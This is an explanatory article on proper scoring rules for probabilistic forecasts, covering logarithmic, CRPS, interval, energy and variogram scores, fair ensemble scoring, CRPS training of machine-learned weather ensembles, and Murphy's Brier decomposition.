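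Differences in the logarithmic score have a direct meaning, though. If one forecaster's total is lower than another's by D, the first gave the whole record of outcomes a probability e^D times as high. This ratio is a Bayes factor, and Gneiting and Raftery note that Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence. In the betting game described earlier, always forecasting 80 percent gives a total score of 9.16 after five wet and five dry days, and always forecasting 50 percent gives 6.93. The difference is 2.23, and e^2.23 is about 9.3, the gambler's capital in pounds.

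For the same reason, fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters with the lowest mean logarithmic score. Other proper scores can replace the logarithmic score. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained neural networks that predict one column of a table from the others. The networks' performance depended on the score used for training, and training on a particular score did not always give the best result on that score. Because these scores are proper, they all have the same optimum with unlimited data, but they can lead to different models when data are limited.

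### Densities and the logarithmic score

For a numerical quantity the logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalizes wide forecast distributions, and the second penalizes the error, measured in standard deviations. The second term is half the squared error, so an outcome five standard deviations from the centre adds 12.5 to the penalty and one ten standard deviations away adds 50. A few such outcomes can dominate an average over thousands of forecasts.

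Like the logarithmic entropy, the score changes with the unit of measurement, but by the same amount for every forecaster, so the differences between their scores stay the same.

A more serious fault appears when the outcomes are discrete. Suppose temperatures are recorded in whole degrees, and a forecaster believes in a normal distribution centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecaster could instead issue a density with a spike 0.001 degrees wide at each whole degree. If the recorded temperature is 23 °C, this lowers the penalty from 2.74 to −4.18, although the forecaster knows nothing more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. It disappears if forecasters give probabilities for the recorded values or if the evaluator uses a score based on the CDF.

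Some forecasters can supply a mean and a variance but no density. The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* needs only these:

(y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is equivalent to the logarithmic score for a normal forecast, and it remains proper for other distributions with a finite mean and variance. It resembles the improper criterion discussed earlier, which adds the squared error to the variance, but it divides the squared error by the variance and so penalizes a forecaster who states too small a variance. The score depends only on the forecast's mean and variance, so it can't distinguish a two-peaked forecast from a normal one with the same mean and variance.

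### Should probability near the outcome count?

The logarithmic score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Suppose three candidates stand in an election and the first one wins. One forecaster gave them 50, 50 and 0 percent, and another gave them 48, 26 and 26 percent. The first forecaster has the better logarithmic score, 0.69 against 0.73, where lower is better. The second has the better Brier score, summed over the three candidates, 0.41 against 0.50, because the first put 50 percent on a single loser.

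José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place close to the true value. He also showed that, under regularity conditions, a proper local score must have the form −a log f(y) plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Bröcker and Smith likewise conclude that a continuous variable has effectively only one proper local score.

The reason is easiest to see with categories. Let s(p) be the penalty when the outcome had stated probability p. A forecaster who believes the probabilities qᵢ chooses stated probabilities pᵢ, which must add up to 1, to minimize the expected penalty Σ qᵢ s(pᵢ). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one category to another makes no difference, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) has the same value for every category. If the score is proper, pᵢ = qᵢ is a minimum, so q s′(q) must be equal for any two probabilities that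 can occur in the same forecast. With three or more categories, q s′(q) must therefore equal the same constant, −a, for every q, which makes s(q) equal to −a log q plus a constant. With only two categories, q and 1 − q are the only probabilities that occur together, so many other scores meet the condition, including the Brier score.

One can loosen the definition of locality by letting the score depend on how the density changes at the outcome as well as on its height there. For a single quantity, the *Hyvärinen score* is

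(log f)″(y) + ½ [(log f)′(y)]².

The Hyvärinen score is strictly proper for sufficiently smooth densities. It depends on the forecast density f only through derivatives of log f, so it can be computed even when f is known only up to a constant factor. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimizing this score is the basis of score-based modelling in machine learning.

Atmospheric scientists had already taken the opposite view from Bernardo's, proposing scores around 1970 that give credit for probability placed near the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, illustrates their concern with three ordered categories. If one forecaster is certain of a cold season, another is certain of a near-normal one, and the season turns out warm, the Brier and logarithmic scores penalize both equally, although the second was closer.

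The *ranked probability score* corrects this by adding up Brier scores for cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σⱼ (Fⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where Fⱼ is the forecast probability of category j or any lower one, and yⱼ is 1 if the outcome was in that range and 0 otherwise. The forecaster who was certain of cold gets a penalty of 2, and the one who was certain of a near-normal season gets 1.

Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Someone who compares two forecasters as rival hypotheses, with the outcome as evidence, has good reason to use a local score, because the Bayes factor depends only on the probabilities given to what happened. Someone who acts on forecasts has reason to care about distance. A farmer who prepared for a near-normal season is probably better placed for a warm one than a farmer who prepared for cold. Distance has no meaning for the three candidates, though, unless they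 have a natural order.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS extends the ranked probability score to numerical quantities. It adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "the outcome will be x or lower" over every threshold x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Take the earlier temperature forecast, centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and an outcome of 23 °C. The forecast gave an 84 percent chance to 22 °C or less, which did not happen, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.71. It gave a 98 percent chance to 24 °C or less, which did happen, so the score there is about 0.0005. The total area under these scores is 1.99 °C. The CRPS has the unit of the outcome because it multiplies squared probabilities, which have no unit, by degrees.

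An equivalent form uses expected distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second might seem to reward vagueness, but a wider forecast usually increases the first term too. If the outcomes really come from F, the first term averages E|X − X′|, so the expected penalty is half of that distance, which is smaller for sharper forecasts.

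The third form goes through quantiles:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ (1{y ≤ F⁻¹(α)} − α)(F⁻¹(α) − y) dα.

The expression inside the integral is the quantile score, discussed below, at level α.

For a normal forecast there is a closed formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ the density and CDF of N(0, 1),

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

The table applies it to three forecasts for the day when the temperature reached 23 °C.

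| Forecast | E\|X − y\| | ½ E\|X − X′\| | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centre 20, standard deviation 2 | 3.12 | 1.13 | 1.99 °C | 2.74 |
| Normal, centre 20, standard deviation 1 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 2.44 °C | 5.42 |
| Exactly 20 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 °C | infinite |

All three forecasts have the same centre and differ only in the confidence they express. The sharper normal forecast scores worse than the wider one because 23 °C is three standard deviations from its centre. The CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error, so one can compare a forecast of 20 °C directly with a probabilistic one. The median of the forecast distribution minimizes the expected absolute error. A guide to prediction scores on R-universe, a repository of statistical software, warns that applied researchers often use the mean instead, which makes the comparison less clear.

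The CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error when the error is large. If the temperature had been 30 °C, the wider normal forecast would have scored 8.9 °C, and at 40 °C it would have scored 18.9 °C, while its logarithmic score would have risen from 14.1 to 51.6. The CRPS also works when a single value has positive probability, as with a rainfall forecast that gives a 60 percent chance to no rain. The CRPS can also be computed for finite ensembles, but they raise problems that the next section covers.

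The CRPS can be too mild on forecasts that rule out what then happens. If the outcome is 23 °C, a forecast that spreads all its probability evenly between 23.2 and 23.4 °C scores 0.27 °C, while a normal forecast centred on 23 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C scores 0.47 °C. The first forecast gets the better (lower) score even though it gave the outcome zero probability. That is reasonable for someone choosing a coat, but the logarithmic score, which gives the first forecast an infinite penalty, may be more appropriate for an engineer who has to know which temperatures can be ruled out.

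The CRPS also penalizes overly narrow forecasts relatively lightly. If the true standard deviation is 1, forecasting 0.5 raises the expected CRPS by 0.046, while forecasting 2 raises it by 0.092. Under the logarithmic score, the corresponding penalties are 0.81 and 0.32.

The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast variable, which makes it easy to read but gives more weight to uncertain days. If a forecaster states half the true standard deviation, the expected CRPS rises by 0.046 °C on a day when the true standard deviation is 1 °C and by 0.46 °C on a day when it is 10 °C. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.81 on both days. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) discusses research that calls this property of the CRPS scale dependence and warns that it can produce unintuitive rankings when volatility changes over time. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules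 and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, introduced a scale-invariant version of the CRPS. They worked with expert forecasts, which often mix quantities with different units, so a plain average of the CRPS would be meaningless.

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* lets users emphasize some thresholds over others by multiplying the Brier score at each threshold x by a weight w(x) before adding up. A flood agency could set the weight to 1 above a dangerous river level and 0 below it, which has the same effect as raising every lower level, forecast or observed, to the dangerous one. The score stays proper because the weights don't depend on the outcome. Multiplying the whole score by a weight that does, as in the earlier example of the financial crisis, would encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

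### Quantiles and intervals

Sometimes a forecaster issues only a few quantiles or an interval. For a stated α-quantile q, the *quantile score* is

(1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

The quantile score penalizes a forecast q of the α-quantile in the unit of the outcome. For a temperature forecast at α = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for each degree by which the outcome exceeds q and 0.1 for each degree by which it falls short. Raising q slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 per degree when the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 per degree when the outcome is lower. These changes balance on average when the outcome has a 10 percent chance of exceeding q, so the true 0.9-quantile has the lowest expected penalty. At α = 0.5, the score is half the absolute error.

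The quantile score evaluates only one point of the distribution. Gneiting and Raftery show that it remains proper with s(q) − s(y) in place of q − y, for any nondecreasing function s. This answered Cervera and Muñoz, who had asked whether the linear version was the only possibility. If s is the logarithm, the score depends on relative errors, which suits quantities such as populations or prices.

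A central 90 percent interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile. In general, for a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the *interval score* is

The interval score evaluates a central (1 − α) prediction interval with lower bound l and upper bound u against the observed value y. The score is the interval's width, u − l, plus a penalty if y falls outside the interval. The penalty is (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l and (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u. Lower scores are better, so the score rewards narrow intervals that contain the observation.

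The interval score equals the quantile scores of the interval's two ends added together and multiplied by 2/α. This works out to the width of the interval plus, when the observation falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α per unit of distance from the nearer end. For a 90 percent interval, the penalty is 20 per unit. On the 23 °C day, the 90 percent interval of the wider normal forecast runs from 16.7 to 23.3 °C and scores 6.6 °C. The interval of the sharper forecast ends at 21.6 °C, so it misses the observation and scores 30.4 °C.

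The interval score is proper for the same reason as the quantile score. Raising the upper end u by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α times as much whenever the outcome is above u. On average, these effects cancel when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves an equal chance of a miss on each side. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, an online forum post that recommends a score of this kind, also notes this property. It advises measuring intervals on a logarithmic scale so that the lower end still matters. On the ordinary scale, extending an interval of 1,000 to 1,000,000 down to 10 would widen it by only about 0.1 percent.

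Hamill and the meteorologist Daniel Wilks used an equivalent score for 50 percent intervals in 1995 and wrote that they saw no obvious way to game it. Because the score is proper, gaming it cannot help a forecaster who wants to minimize the expected penalty. Statnett (2026), Norway's electricity grid operator, uses the interval score alongside coverage and average width to compare forecasts of power flows. Many forecasters of COVID-19 cases and deaths issued intervals at several levels but no full distribution, so evaluators could not apply the logarithmic score. They could still score the intervals, and averaging twice the quantile score over many evenly spaced levels approximates the CRPS.

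Only the interval's two ends count, so the score doesn't depend on how the forecast spreads probability between them. It also requires a central interval, which can be a poor summary of the forecast. For the two-peaked forecast of the passing front, the central 90 percent interval must include temperatures around 17 °C, which the forecaster considers nearly impossible.

### Three intervals with the same coverage

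Coverage and average width together may seem enough to judge interval forecasts, but Gneiting and Raftery give an example in which they point to the wrong method. They simulated a series that the statisticians Kabaila and He had studied:

Xₜ₊₁ = ½Xₜ + ½Xₜεₜ + εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent draws from N(0, 1). Given today's value, tomorrow's is normal with mean ½Xₜ and standard deviation |1 + ½Xₜ|. The standard deviation is 1 after a value of 0, for example, and 3 after a value of 4.

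One study compared three ways of making 95 percent intervals for the next value. The conditional interval extends 1.96σ on either side of the current mean, where σ is the current standard deviation. The constant interval always runs between the 2.5 and 97.5 percent points of the long-run distribution. The third method minimizes the average width, subject to 95 percent coverage overall. Its interval is also centred on the current mean, but extends σ√(2 log(7.36/σ)) on either side when σ is below 7.36 and has zero width otherwise.

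| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Constant | 95.08% | 5.45 | 8.0 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.3 |

The results come from 100,000 forecasts per method. The 2005 technical report lists the scores as 9.55, 16.09 and 10.64, about twice what its own formula gives. For the conditional interval, the formula and the average width give 4.77, so the table shows half of each printed score. Halving the scores does not change the order of the three methods.

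The third method achieves its small average width by covering too much in calm periods and too little in volatile ones. A comparison based only on overall coverage and average width would still favor it. By its formula, the interval contains 98 percent of outcomes when the standard deviation is 0.5, 89 percent when it is 2 and 73 percent when it is 4. At 7.36 and above, when the next value is hardest to predict, the interval shrinks to a single point. The misses are then large, and the interval score adds a penalty of 40 per unit of distance between the outcome and the interval.

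Kabaila had proposed handling such cases with an extra criterion for how coverage and width should vary with conditions. Gneiting and Raftery consider proper scores simpler and more rigorous, because the interval from the true conditional distribution has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. But a single mean score doesn't show what is wrong with a forecast, so *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) splits the interval score into parts to check whether intervals have the right coverage under different conditions as well as on average.

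## How are ensembles and joint forecasts of several quantities scored?

The simplest way to score an ensemble is to treat its M members as the whole forecast, with probability 1/M on each. The expected distances in the CRPS then become averages over the members x₁, …, x_M:

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σₘ Σₗ |xₘ − xₗ|.

Suppose three runs of a weather model forecast highs of 18, 20 and 24 °C, and the temperature reaches 23 °C. The members miss by 5, 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 3. The distances between members are 2, 4 and 6 degrees. Each counts twice in the double sum, so the sum is 24, and dividing it by 18 gives 1.33. Subtracting this from the average miss gives a score of 1.67 °C.

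### The penalty for a small ensemble

This score depends on M even if nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose the members and the outcome are all independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two such draws are 2σ/√π apart on average, so that is the expected value of the first term. The double sum covers M² pairs, but M of them pair a member with itself, at distance zero. The second term therefore averages only (1 − 1/M)σ/√π, and the expected score is

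(1 + 1/M) σ/√π.

With σ = 1 this is 0.68 for 5 members and 0.58 for 50, against 0.56 for the distribution itself.

Part of this penalty is justified, because five numbers describe a distribution less well than fifty do. But it can mislead someone comparing models. A model with exactly the right spread and 8 members scores 0.63, slightly worse than the 0.62 scored by a model with half the right spread and 50 members.

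The plain formula also gives better scores to ensembles that are too narrow. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014) calculates the spread with the best expected score when the outcome is normal. It is 0.38 of the true standard deviation with 2 members, 0.63 with 4 and 0.79 with 8. (The same calculation gives 0.96 with 50.) Randomly scattered members add noise to the score, and a modeller can reduce that noise by pulling them toward the centre. Ferro's simplest case is an event with a 25 percent chance and an ensemble of one member. A member drawn at random with the right chance has an expected Brier score of 0.375, while a member that never forecasts the event gets a better score of 0.25.

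The *fair* CRPS removes the bias by averaging only over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σₘ Σₗ |xₘ − xₗ|.

In the example with three members, the last term rises from 1.33 to 2, and the score falls from 1.67 to 1 °C. For any ensemble of at least two members, the expected score is now the CRPS of the distribution the members are drawn from. Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The fair version of the Brier score subtracts p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from the usual score, where p is the share of the M members that forecast the event.

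The correction is often small. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts that Ferro examined, it lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 mm per month and from 42 to 39, and did not change their ranking. Other scores can have the opposite bias. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds that the uncorrected logarithmic score favors ensembles that are too wide. The score is computed from a normal density fitted to the members, and a few members that happen to agree closely can produce a density that receives a very large penalty.

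Which version to use depends on what is being judged. The scoringrules documentation (*Ensemble forecasts*) recommends the plain formula by default, because decision-makers have only the members to work with. The fair formula suits a comparison of the models that produced the members.

### Members that are not independent draws

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A forecaster free to choose the members could get a perfect score every time by placing one extremely low and the other extremely high. Independent draws from a very wide distribution don't achieve this, because both often land on the same side of the outcome, far from it.

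The fair formula therefore works only if the members are independent draws. Ferro shows that for some kinds of dependence between members, no useful fair score exists. The plain formula also rewards deliberate placement of members. Under it, the best two-member forecast consists of the 25 and 75 percent quantiles. For a standard normal outcome, these score 0.64 on average, while two random draws from the correct distribution score 0.85.

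This problem arises with GenCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learned ensemble, which starts its members from a limited set of initial states taken from a physics-based ensemble. A larger ensemble would have to reuse those states. *GenCast* (2023) therefore reports the plain CRPS, because the fair version would extrapolate to an infinite ensemble as if the supply of new starting states were unlimited.

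### Several quantities at once

A grid operator with two wind farms needs more reserve power if the wind tends to drop at both at once than if the two vary independently. The chance of low wind at each farm isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The difference is in the *joint distribution* of the two wind speeds, which is ignored when each farm is scored separately. For example, shuffling the ensemble members' values at one farm removes any relationship between the farms but leaves the CRPS at each unchanged.

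The *energy score* extends the CRPS to a list of quantities:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and ‖X − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For a single quantity this distance is |X − y|, so the energy score equals the CRPS. The plain and fair ensemble formulas still apply, with ‖·‖ in place of |·|. Quantities in different units need rescaling first, or the quantity with the largest numbers dominates the score.

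The energy score is strictly proper, so a wrong joint distribution always has a worse expected score, but the difference can be small. Suppose the departures from average wind at the two sites are normal with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. One forecaster has everything right except the correlation, which they put at 0.5, and another treats the sites as independent. The table shows how much worse than the ideal forecast each would score on average.

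| Score | Forecast correlation 0.5 | Forecast correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each site | 0% | 0% |
| Energy score | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| CRPS of the sum of the two sites | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| CRPS of the difference between the sites | 6.5% | 23% |
| Variogram score (below) | 59% | 268% |

Missing a correlation of 0.8 altogether raises the energy score by only 3 percent, about as much as overstating the spread at both sites by 37 percent. In a comparison of real systems, modest differences in centre and spread can easily hide such an error. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) computes the score over the neighbourhood of each grid point and averages the results, to try to make it more sensitive to local relationships. Two forecasts that differ only in how distant places vary together can then get the same score,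 so the paper adds a small share of the global energy score, which makes the combination strictly proper again.

### The variogram score

The CRPS of the difference between the sites reacts more strongly because the difference is where a wrong correlation shows up most. The *variogram score*, which Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed in 2015, builds on this by comparing how far apart the values at each pair of sites are with how far apart the forecast said they would be:

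VS(F, y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The weights wᵢⱼ let the evaluator emphasize pairs that are close together. The evaluator also chooses the positive number p, which is 1 in the table. If the sites have a correlation of 0.8, they differ by 0.50 on average, but a forecaster who treats them as independent expects a difference of 1.13. The percentages in the table exaggerate the variogram score's advantage over the energy score, because the variogram score also varies more from case to case.

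The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, and it misses some large errors. A forecast that is 5 m/s too windy everywhere gets the same score as one without the bias, because the differences between sites don't change. Since the formula uses absolute differences, forecasting that the northern site will be 5 m/s windier than the southern one scores the same as forecasting the reverse. Only the average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ matters, so with p = 1 a forecast that the difference is certain to be 2 m/s scores the same as one that gives equal chances to 0 and 4 m/s. Evaluators should use it together with a score for the values themselves. A sum of proper scores with positive weights is still proper.

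One can also apply the CRPS to any quantity computed from the joint forecast, such as a region's average rainfall or its highest wind speed. This score is easy to explain to users, but which errors it detects depends heavily on the quantity. In the table, the CRPS of the sum of the two sites is even less sensitive to the wrong correlation than the energy score.

### Ranks for joint forecasts

A rank histogram for one quantity shows where the outcome ranks among the ensemble members, but a joint forecast consists of lists of numbers, which have no natural order. The usual solution is to reduce the outcome and each of the M members to one number apiece by the same rule, then rank the outcome's number among all M + 1. For a perfect ensemble, the histogram is flat whichever rule one uses.

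Different rules reveal different faults. In the example with two sites, the forecaster who treats them as independent has a flat histogram at each site. If the rule is to add the two values, the histogram is U-shaped, with about 17 percent of outcomes in the lowest tenth of a large ensemble and another 17 percent in the highest. The forecast sums are too narrow because they include too few days when both sites are windy. If the rule is to take the difference, only about 0.2 percent of outcomes fall in each of these tenths, and the histogram has a steep hump.

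Two general-purpose rules are the *average rank* and the *multivariate rank*. The average rank of a list is the mean of its ranks at the individual sites. Missing correlation gives a U-shaped histogram, but so does too little spread, so the histogram needs to be read alongside those for single sites. The multivariate rank counts how many of the M + 1 lists are at or below a given list at every site, with ties broken at random. It works poorly with many sites. At 20 independent sites, the chance that one list is below another everywhere is about one in a million, so nearly all lists tie, and the random tie-breaking makes the histogram flat for good and bad forecasts alike.

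### Training on a proper score

A forecaster can choose model settings by their mean score on past cases using any proper score, not only the logarithmic score used in maximum likelihood. Gneiting and Raftery call this *optimum score estimation*. Waghmare and Ziegel compare it with ordinary regression, where minimizing the squared error recovers the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. Minimizing a strictly proper score recovers the whole distribution of the outcome given the same information.

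The first machine-learned global weather models were trained to minimize squared error. If a front could arrive either in the morning or in the evening, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the two, which will never happen. The models' forecasts grew smoother with lead time, and ensembles built from these models had too little spread.

A neural network for weather forecasting can be trained with the CRPS, which needs only samples, whereas maximum likelihood needs a density that is hard to write down for the millions of numbers that describe the atmosphere. The network takes the current weather and some random numbers and returns one possible future. Running it twice with different random numbers gives two members, and the fair CRPS of the pair is used to adjust the network. Two members are enough in training because the expected fair score doesn't depend on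 the number of members, so the finished network can produce 50. Training on pairs with the plain CRPS formula would push the network toward ensembles that are far too narrow, with 0.38 of the right spread in Ferro's normal example.

Training with the fair CRPS also requires independent ensemble members. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the score is no longer fair when members depend on each other. A network that generated a pair of members jointly could learn to push them apart until the outcome always fell between them.

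### Weather ensembles built this way

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a system into operation on 1 July 2025. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The network has 229 million parameters and forecasts six hours ahead, using each forecast as input for the next until it reaches 15 days. It was trained first on ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017, then on the centre's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023, which are best estimates of the state of the atmosphere made by combining observations with a physical model. Training the version with about 30 km resolution took about a week on 128 graphics processors, using two-member ensembles.

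Its training score was 95 percent fair CRPS and 5 percent plain CRPS. With the fair score alone, if one member of a pair matches the outcome exactly, the other can be anywhere without penalty. Exact matches are more likely when a computer rounds its numbers heavily to save time. With the mixture, the penalty in this case is one eightieth of the other member's distance from the outcome.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from a machine-learned ensemble for February to September 2024 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a resolution of 9 km. The machine-learned ensemble was better by 5 to 20 percent for most variables above the surface, but it could be worse at 100 hPa (roughly 16 km up) and higher. Its spread was too wide for some variables, notably the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. The researchers think the likely cause is that both ensembles start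 from the same states, which include extra perturbations that a more accurate model may not need.

The CRPS at single points depends only on the distribution at each point, so it doesn't constrain how neighbouring points vary together. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) illustrates this with sine waves of random phase. At any one point, long and short waves have the same distribution of values, so the fair CRPS doesn't depend on the wavelength of the forecast. The paper also compares two versions of the ECMWF model, one trained with the score at single points and the other with separate scores for a smoothed map and the remaining fine detail. The two had nearly identical fair CRPS in the test year, but the first had more small-scale variability than the real atmosphere, visible as wiggly contour lines on the weather map.

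ECMWF adopted the multi-scale training score in *AIFS ENS v2*, which replaced the first version on 12 May 2026 and issues 51 forecasts four times a day. In December 2026 the centre announced an experimental offshoot for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the offshoot matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six.

### Does the training score give a home advantage?

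Comparing these systems by the CRPS may favor them, because they are trained to minimize it. The problem is limited because the CRPS is proper, so training on it doesn't reward forecasts that misrepresent the information in the network's inputs. But no real network finds the true distribution. Training picks the forecast that does best on the training score among the imperfect ones the network can produce, and training on a different objective balances the errors differently.

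Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield tested how much this matters by training the same design of network on three scores: the almost fair CRPS, the global energy score, and the neighbourhood energy score with its small global share. The three networks' 8-member forecasts for 2022 were broadly similar on the standard measures. In the tropics, the network trained on the neighbourhood score did somewhat better and the one trained on the global energy score somewhat worse, although the usual CRPS comparison might have been expected to favor the network trained on CRPS. At least for this network, which has a coarse resolution of about 110 km, the advantage of being evaluated on the training score looks small.

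Testing a system on quantities it did not train on is a more direct check. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) did this for FGN, a Google DeepMind system trained on the fair CRPS of pairs of forecasts at single points. They compared it with GenCast, which learned to model the joint distribution of the weather by removing noise step by step. Both systems produced 56-member ensembles for 2023, a year neither had trained on.

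| Measure | Average improvement of FGN over GenCast |
|---|---|
| CRPS at single points | 6.5% |
| Error of the ensemble mean | 5.8% |
| CRPS of regional averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of regional maxima | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| CRPS of the height difference between two pressure surfaces | 7.8% |

The advantage is about as large in the lower four rows, which depend on relationships between places or variables. It should be smaller there if it came only from training on the test score. For lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's average forecast tracks of tropical cyclones were also as accurate as GenCast's at lead times about a day shorter.

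Nothing in the training score guaranteed this. Separate models for each location could all have an excellent CRPS and still produce a nonsensical map. Alet and colleagues think the explanation lies in the network, which derives all the randomness in a map of 87 million numbers from just 32 random ones, so that it can hardly vary one place without varying others. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training score, because FGN combines four networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. A single smaller FGN network still beat GenCast on almost every measure, though. (The four networks contribute 14 members each, so the members aren't independent draws, and Alet and colleagues used the plain CRPS for the test.)

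The choice of reference data can also favor one system. Early in the forecast, ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble can look worse than the physics-based one when both are compared with the physics-based system's own analysis. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this deficit disappears when the forecasts are compared with measurements from weather balloons and ground stations. However, the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting wind speed 10 metres above the ground when compared with station measurements.

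## How does a score for yes-or-no events split into calibration and discrimination?

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on five days, three of which are wet, and a 20 percent chance on five other days, one of which is wet. The Brier penalty is 0.04 on each of the seven days when the forecast favored the actual outcome and 0.64 on each of the other three, so the mean is 0.22. A constant forecast of 40 percent, the overall share of wet days, would have scored 0.24.

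The forecaster did slightly better than the constant forecast, but the mean score doesn't show why the margin is so small. The forecaster may know little about the weather, or may know a good deal but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates these two faults.

Let group k contain the n_k occasions, out of n in total, on which the forecast was p_k. Let f_k be the share of those occasions on which the event occurred, and f̄ the share over all occasions. The algebra that gave the expected Brier penalty of a misstated belief also works for averages within a group:

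mean penalty in group k = (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all the outcomes, f̄(1 − f̄), is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around f̄. Averaging the penalties over the groups and substituting gives

mean Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(f_k − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄).

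These three terms are *miscalibration* (MCB), *discrimination* (DSC) and *uncertainty* (UNC). Murphy called the first two reliability and resolution, and many meteorologists still do, although a large "reliability" term means an unreliable forecast.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Squared distance from the forecast | Squared distance from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
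| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.02 (MCB) | 0.04 (DSC) |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is the same for all forecasters of the same days. A forecaster therefore beats the constant forecast only if discrimination exceeds miscalibration, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats as the criterion for a useful forecast.

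### A recipe for other scores

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter way to get the same three numbers. It uses the mean scores of the original forecasts, their recalibrated versions (here 60 percent in place of 80) and a constant reference forecast. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones, discrimination is how much better the recalibrated ones score than the reference, and uncertainty is the score of the reference. The method is not specific to the Brier score.

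| | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as issued | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| Recalibrated forecasts | 0.20 | 0.587 |
| Constant 40% | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| MCB | 0.02 | 0.052 |
| DSC | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| UNC | 0.24 | 0.673 |

The recipe leaves two choices open, one of which is the reference forecast. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever people would use if the forecasts were unavailable, and that the long-run frequency is often a poor choice when the outcomes have seasons, trends or persistence. If 60 percent of winter days and 20 percent of summer days are wet, a forecaster who knows only the season has a discrimination of 0.04 measured against the year-round average of 40 percent, and zero measured against each season's own average.

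The other choice is how to recalibrate. If the recalibrated forecasts score worse than the originals, the miscalibration is negative, which makes no sense. Siegert avoids this by keeping the original forecasts in that case and reporting a miscalibration of zero.

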